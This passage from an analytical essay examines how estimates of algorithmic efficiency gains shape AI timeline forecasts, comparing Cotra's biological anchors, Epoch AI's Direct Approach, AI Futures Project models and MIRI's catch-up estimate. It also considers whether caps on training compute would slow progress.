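where g is the yearly growth in training compute and a is the yearly efficiency gain. The forecaster also estimates a threshold, the compute that the ability would take with today's methods. If the threshold is T times today's largest training run, effective compute reaches it after

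t = ln T ÷ ln(g × a) years.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* puts g at about 4. The table below uses that figure and an invented threshold of a million times today's largest run.

| Study | What it measured | Yearly gain | Gain over five years | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, NanoGPT speedrun | FLOPs to train a small GPT-2 to a fixed loss, 2019 to 2026 | 1.6 | 10 | 7.4 |
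| Hernandez and Brown | FLOPs to match AlexNet on ImageNet, 2012 to 2019 | 1.68 | 13 | 7.2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Compute to reach a given loss on two text collections, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 243 | 5.6 |
| MIRI | Compute to reach a given average score on ten benchmarks, 2023 to 2025 | 16 | 1,050,000 | 3.3 |

Compounded over five years, the lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of 100,000, but the resulting dates are only about four years apart. This is because the date depends on the logarithm of the rate, and compute growth accounts for much of the progress toward the threshold in every row. The choice of rate matters more if compute growth slows. If companies stopped raising their budgets and compute grew only 1.3-fold a year as chips got cheaper, the threshold would be 19 years away at a rate of 1.6, 10 years at 3 and 4.6 years at 16.

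### Cotra's biological anchors

*Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020) used this method to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated the compute threshold in six ways, mostly by comparison with biology. Each estimate had its own halving time for the compute needed and a limit on how far better methods could reduce it.

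| Basis of the estimate | FLOPs needed with 2020 methods (median) | Halving time | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain's computation while growing up | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100 |
| A neural network that learns from short tasks | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100 |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome suggests | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000 |
| A neural network that learns from medium-length tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000 |
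| A neural network that learns from long tasks | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000 |
| All the computation in animal brains during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000 |

These halving times correspond to yearly gains of 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold. They are longer than those in Cotra's starting evidence, which were 16 months from Hernandez and Brown and 13 to 36 months from a colleague's summary of Grace's six domains. Cotra lengthened them because large groups of researchers had worked directly on narrow problems with clear scores, but nobody could do that for a transformative model, since none existed to test. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement, in which case halving its compute would take several discoveries instead of one.

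Cotra admitted doing very little research on algorithmic progress, and the report's median date was around 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander blames the forecast's error mainly on the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of the model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, including 1.3-fold from algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated 10.7-fold, including 3.0-fold from algorithms. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, its median date moved from 2043 to 2030.

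Alexander attributes the error to AlexNet's score being an easy target, and says progress is faster on hard ones. The ImageNet evidence for this is weak, since Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same halving time at a much harder score. A simpler explanation is that Cotra reduced the ImageNet rate from about 1.7 to 1.3, while the later estimate for language models was 3.0. The reduction accounts for about 30% of the error, and the difference between the ImageNet and language model estimates accounts for the rest.

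The 3.0 is uncertain because it comes from Ho and colleagues' regression, which has an interval of 1.5 to 64. Agreement between a corrected model and forecasters' current beliefs is also a weak test, because most forecasters have seen the same estimates.

Anyone who updates Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress should also reconsider her limits on the total. If compute requirements halved every two years, it would take 20 years to reach the thousandfold limit for medium-length tasks. At 3-fold a year, it would take a little over six, after which the model would allow no further algorithmic progress.

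### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Epoch AI published a similar forecast in 2023 with a threshold that doesn't depend on biology. It starts from DeepMind's scaling law for language models and asks how much compute a model would need before expert readers could no longer easily tell its scientific papers from human ones. The forecast then multiplies three quantities for each year:

effective compute = dollars spent × FLOPs per dollar × algorithmic gain.

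A computer draws each uncertain input at random many times. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the share of draws in which effective compute exceeds the threshold by then.

To estimate the algorithmic gain, Epoch AI started with Erdil and Besiroglu's ImageNet rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude (2.5-fold) a year. It multiplied the 0.4 by a "domain transfer" factor, because progress toward transformative AI might be faster or slower than progress in image recognition. The factor came from a poll of Epoch's staff and has a median of 0.66. The result is about 1.8-fold a year, or 21-fold over five years, compared with 100-fold without the factor. The technical appendix uses a base rate of 0.55 instead of 0.4, apparently left over from an earlier staff poll, which would raise the result to 2.3-fold a year.

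The forecast also caps total algorithmic progress after 2023, at a median of roughly 160,000-fold. Progress would take about 20 years to reach that cap at 1.8-fold a year, so the cap has little effect on the early dates. At 16-fold a year, it would take a little over four years.

The median date was 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI described this as an extrapolation of trends, not its overall opinion. Much of the range comes from uncertainty about the threshold, for which Epoch also relied on staff polls. The guess for how much text a reader would need to tell the model from an expert ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens.

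### Forecasts that fit the threshold to a trend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaces the brain comparisons with recent test results. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters set the threshold by extrapolating METR's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people.

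They also dropped the assumption that efficiency grows at a fixed rate. In their model, the rate depends on researchers' work, help from AI and the compute available for experiments, and each further gain is harder to find. An earlier version left out diminishing returns and experiment compute. With one forecaster's median settings, the new version moved a similar milestone back by about five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Diminishing returns and less help from early AI systems accounted for about two of those years, and experiment compute for one.

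The efficiency rate has less effect on the forecast date when the threshold is fitted to a trend. In Cotra's model, a higher rate makes the forecast date earlier. With a fitted threshold, a higher rate also means that recent models used more effective compute to achieve their gains, which raises the threshold and largely cancels the first effect. If present trends would reach a milestone in ten years, they would do so whether efficiency grows 1.6-fold or 16-fold a year.

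The efficiency rate matters once compute growth changes. If compute growth dropped from 4-fold to 1.3-fold a year and nothing else changed, those ten years would become 25 with efficiency growing 1.6-fold a year, 18 with 3-fold growth, and 14 with 16-fold growth.

The forecasters have since revised their dates several times. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then added two other ways to set the threshold, from AI companies' revenue and from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is now 2-fold, that the amount above 1 doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to 20-fold. The amount above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes

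log₂(19) × 5 ≈ 21 months.

This simple version needs no efficiency rate. All three methods gave similar dates, which is mildly reassuring, though the same few people chose the settings for each.

The mid-2026 update also points out that effective compute is undefined until someone chooses a measure of ability, because "equally capable" has to mean equal on some score. AI Futures Project now displays a combined benchmark score by default and doubts that a single training compute figure can still describe how capable a model will be.

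### Catch-up progress

The highest rate in the table comes from MIRI's December 2025 analysis, which puts catch-up progress at 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match what an earlier model could do. The analysis used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each of several scores, it found the models that had reached that score with the least compute to date and fitted a line through them. The median slope was 16-fold a year. Averaging the slopes on a logarithmic scale, with weights the author chose by judgment, gave 57-fold, which is rounded up to 60 in the title.

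A speedrun controls nearly all the factors that this analysis lets vary. The models in this analysis learned from any data their developers could get, including text written by larger models, and could use any amount of compute to answer a question. Their scores include the benefits of post-training, but the compute figures mostly cover only pretraining. So 16-fold is a poor estimate of how much learning algorithms improved, but it may be a good estimate of how fast the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls.

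The individual slopes range from 2-fold a year at one score to 30,000-fold a year at another. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, an xAI model that used an unusually large amount of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same range of scores about a week later with an estimated tenth as much compute, but the field almost certainly did not become ten times as efficient in a week. The median is safer to use than the average because removing Grok 3 and another very large model leaves the median at 16-fold but lowers the average from 57-fold to 44-fold.

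Critics also object that developers increasingly tune their models to well-known benchmarks and that test questions leak into training text, so scores may overstate what newer models can do. Their other objection is that the index includes tests of software tool use, which few developers trained models for in 2023. Both problems make older models look worse and progress look faster.

The other objection is that reasoning training can lower the training compute needed for a given score but makes every answer cost more. MIRI's own example shows both effects. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, equivalent to a 40-fold reduction per year. But the newer model cost more to run because its answers were much longer.

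However, most of the tenfold saving seems to come from the first stage of training rather than from reasoning training, because the two models already had similar scores before post-training. MIRI also argues that the cost of answers matters little for dangerous uses, since one study found that AI could develop a working cyberattack for about $24. That is reasonable for someone worried about misuse, but a company choosing a model for everyday work would care about the longer answers.

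Its overall estimate for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One of the critics, asked to forecast the same index, expected the compute needed to fall about 13-fold in a year, and the two sides disagreed more about how to interpret the number than about its size.

For forecasters, the most important distinction is between matching an existing model and building one with new abilities. Distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but, as Epoch AI notes, it doesn't let developers go beyond the best one with the same compute. The 16-fold rate therefore suits forecasts of when others will be able to copy a system, not of when someone will first build one with a new ability. A developer with a hundredth of the original compute would have to wait about four years to copy a system if efficiency improved 3-fold a year, 20 months at 16-fold and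 13 months at 60-fold.

### Gains that may not multiply

Forecasters who raise a yearly rate to the fifth power assume that each year's gain still applies in the fifth year. One critic gives the example of a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. Its total harvest has not grown a thousandfold. Similarly, researchers may find a filter for training text that helps this year's models, then replace it when larger models need more text than the filter lets through. Training examples written for one benchmark stop helping when developers move on to another.

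If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, but half of each year's gain on a logarithmic scale helps only with that year's models and tests, the lasting gain is √3, or about 1.73-fold a year. After five years, the lasting gains multiplied by the fifth year's temporary gain come to 1.73⁵ × 1.73, or about 27-fold. If all the gains lasted, the total would be 3⁵, or 243-fold.

Both patterns occur in practice. The transformer, Chinchilla's rule for dividing compute and rotary position encoding have stayed useful as models grew by many orders of magnitude. But one comparison of a modern transformer recipe with the 2017 original, on the same text, found a gain of only about 5-fold over six years, or 1.3-fold a year. It left out mixture-of-experts models and better data, so the full gain was larger. In a more extreme example from optimisation software, multiplying the speedups of successive CPLEX versions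 gave a 29,000-fold gain, while running the first and last versions on one set of problems gave 68-fold, though a time limit lowered the second figure.

The objection applies to chains of comparisons in which the target changes, and to any extrapolation into years when developers will want something different from their models. It doesn't apply to a past gain measured directly against one old baseline, such as the 44-fold gain over AlexNet.

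### Floors, contests and other abilities

A fixed target raises a different problem, because the compute needed to reach it can't fall forever. The catch-up figures show how soon this matters. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, an efficient Chinese model from September 2025, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train. If the compute needed to match it fell 60-fold a year, it would reach 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by about August 2029. The NanoGPT speedrun's record programs used that much in late 2025, in runs of two to three minutes on less than a billion tokens. So little text probably can't contain all the knowledge stored in the larger model. At 3-fold a year, compute would take more than 14 years to fall that far.

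Such a floor limits forecasts of how little compute today's abilities will eventually need. It matters less for forecasts of new abilities, because developers move on to a new target before they get near the floor. Cotra and Epoch AI both included limits anyway, but had little evidence for choosing them.

Selection may also bias these estimates upward, because people hold contests on problems where they expect progress and measure it where scores are easy to check. Grace made the same point about the six domains. Speedruns also have the backlog effect, which produced a rate of 6.5-fold a year for NanoGPT when counted from 2024. The estimate for AlexNet's score may instead be too low, because nobody was competing to reach that score with less compute.

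Even an accurate rate for one task may not carry over to others. Part of the progress on ImageNet seems specific to ImageNet. Networks trained to resist deliberately altered pictures score lower on it than ordinary networks but adapt better to some other image tasks, so researchers who looked only at the ImageNet score would have rejected a useful method. The CIFAR-10 programs did well on other small-image datasets, but this is not evidence about programming or scientific reasoning. Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT contest, is a more encouraging case because developers adopted it for very large language models.

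Nobody knows how large the discount for transfer should be. Cotra roughly doubled the halving time, and Epoch AI's staff poll reduced the rate by a third. Both choices are guesses. At a base rate of 3-fold per year, five years of progress would total about 16-fold with Cotra's discount and 39-fold with Epoch AI's.

### The case for extrapolating

Forecasters who extrapolate these rates point out that similar rates appear on different targets and over long periods. Hernandez and Brown found halving times of 16 and 17 months at two levels of ImageNet accuracy, and 13 months for optimisation software over 21 years. For language models, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that correspond to halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months.

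The agreement is weaker than it looks. The 13-month figure comes from multiplying CPLEX speedups together, and the direct comparison gives about two and a half years. Of the three language estimates, one describes loss on text, another is an informal guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and the third tracks the price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware. The estimates could be close by coincidence.

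But some kind of steady progress has clearly continued. Alexander notes that Cotra's assumption of smooth, measurable growth in effective compute has mostly held since 2020, though the rate she assumed was too low. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho checks for progress without complicated statistics. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Ho compares that improvement with the gains from extra compute in earlier GPT models and estimates that efficiency rose 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The comparison covers only one benchmark, and part of the gain may come from learning from larger models.

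A trend can also be steady because researchers keep putting in more work and compute. Extrapolating it for a year or two is then fairly safe. But a change in those inputs could disrupt the trend, so a model that includes them is better suited to longer forecasts.

### Would a cap on large training runs slow progress?

Governments could limit the size of training runs to slow AI down. How well this would work depends on how much progress comes from better methods, and on whether those methods need large runs.

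If the cap stops training compute from growing but leaves the yearly efficiency gain unchanged, the effect on the invented million-fold threshold is as follows.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of progress from efficiency | Years with compute growing 4-fold | Years with compute fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 25% | 7.4 | 29 |
| 3 | 44% | 5.6 | 13 |
| 16 | 67% | 3.3 | 5 |

Some people concerned with AI safety have argued that a permanent cap would at most about double the time to advanced AI, because researchers could keep testing ideas in small runs. The row for a 3-fold gain roughly supports their figure. With a 1.6-fold gain, a cap would delay the threshold by more than 20 years.

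*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives a reason to expect a larger effect. Josephson's team tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Layer normalization, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5-fold. From the literature, the team credited the transformer with a gain of 10-fold to 50-fold at large scale, and judged that the biggest advances give little or no benefit in small models. If so, a cap would make such advances harder to discover and would also prevent most of their benefit.

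Josephson suggests that methods of this kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. On a logarithmic scale, the figures of 3.5 and 10 to 50 imply a share of 65 to 76%. The team had too little compute to test any method at several sizes, so it sorted the methods into two kinds partly by which models had used them.

The transformer also doesn't fit the description very well. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, it was already about six times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOPs, which one H100 can perform in a few seconds. Its inventors needed only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs for their experiments, so a cap aimed at today's largest runs would not have prevented its discovery. The cap would have limited how far its advantage grew, since that advantage kept increasing with compute.

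This second effect could be large. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves imply that if compute grows 4-fold a year, the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows about 1.7-fold a year, even with no new inventions. If an apparent gain of 3-fold a year included this effect, only about 1.75-fold a year would remain once compute stopped growing. The million-fold threshold would then be about 25 years away instead of 13. This calculation relies on the same long extrapolation of the LSTM's curve as before, so it is more useful for illustrating the mechanism than for predicting a date.

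Experience with limited hardware supports parts of both arguments. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's developers clearly found ways to work around a chip shortage. Josephson replies that their most important methods work best at scale, and 2.8 million chip-hours is still far more than most researchers can afford. An experiment that leading companies call small may use hundreds of H100s. Some methods also fail when moved to larger models, and an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI says this happened often. A developer without large runs would therefore have trouble telling which methods to keep.

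The effect of a cap also depends on what it limits. A cap on single training runs would still let companies buy more chips and run more experiments. Josephson expects limits on hardware to slow the discovery of methods that need scale, but not to stop other improvements. AI Futures Project has begun to simulate such policies by modelling the leading company's training run directly, because a better method helps only after someone has trained a model with it.

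Catch-up progress is a problem for regulators who want to keep a particular capability out of reach. If a model needs 10²⁵ FLOPs today, a rule that covers only runs of that size or larger will soon miss equally capable models trained with less compute. If the compute needed falls 3-fold a year, the limit would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² FLOPs after five years. At 16-fold a year, it would have to drop to about 10¹⁹, close to what the NanoGPT speedrun's first program used in 45 minutes on eight chips. Catch-up progress probably can't continue that fast for five years, but two years at that rate would still require a limit 256 times lower.

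Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that much better AI systems might follow within months once AI can fully automate its own development, even if computing power stays fixed. It names two obstacles: the limited number of experiments that the chips can run at once and the months needed to train each new model. Better algorithms would reduce both, since experiments and training would need less computing power.

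Whether progress would then speed up depends on how much efficiency researchers gain by doubling their total effort. If efficiency more than doubles, each round of improvement makes the next one faster. Ho notes that existing estimates of this return assume 3-fold progress a year, and that his own best guess of 10-fold would raise them severalfold. However, the estimates also credit researchers with gains that may have come from using the transformer in larger runs, and correcting this would lower them.

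Ho expects compute to be a strong constraint and leans against very rapid acceleration. He puts about a 15% chance on AI research producing five orders of magnitude of efficiency gains in one year. He allows that AI researchers might get around the constraint by finding methods that bring large gains at the same training compute, or by improving the data. Models improved over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute, and he attributes this more to better data than to methods that need scale. A cap on training runs would do little to stop developers improving their data.
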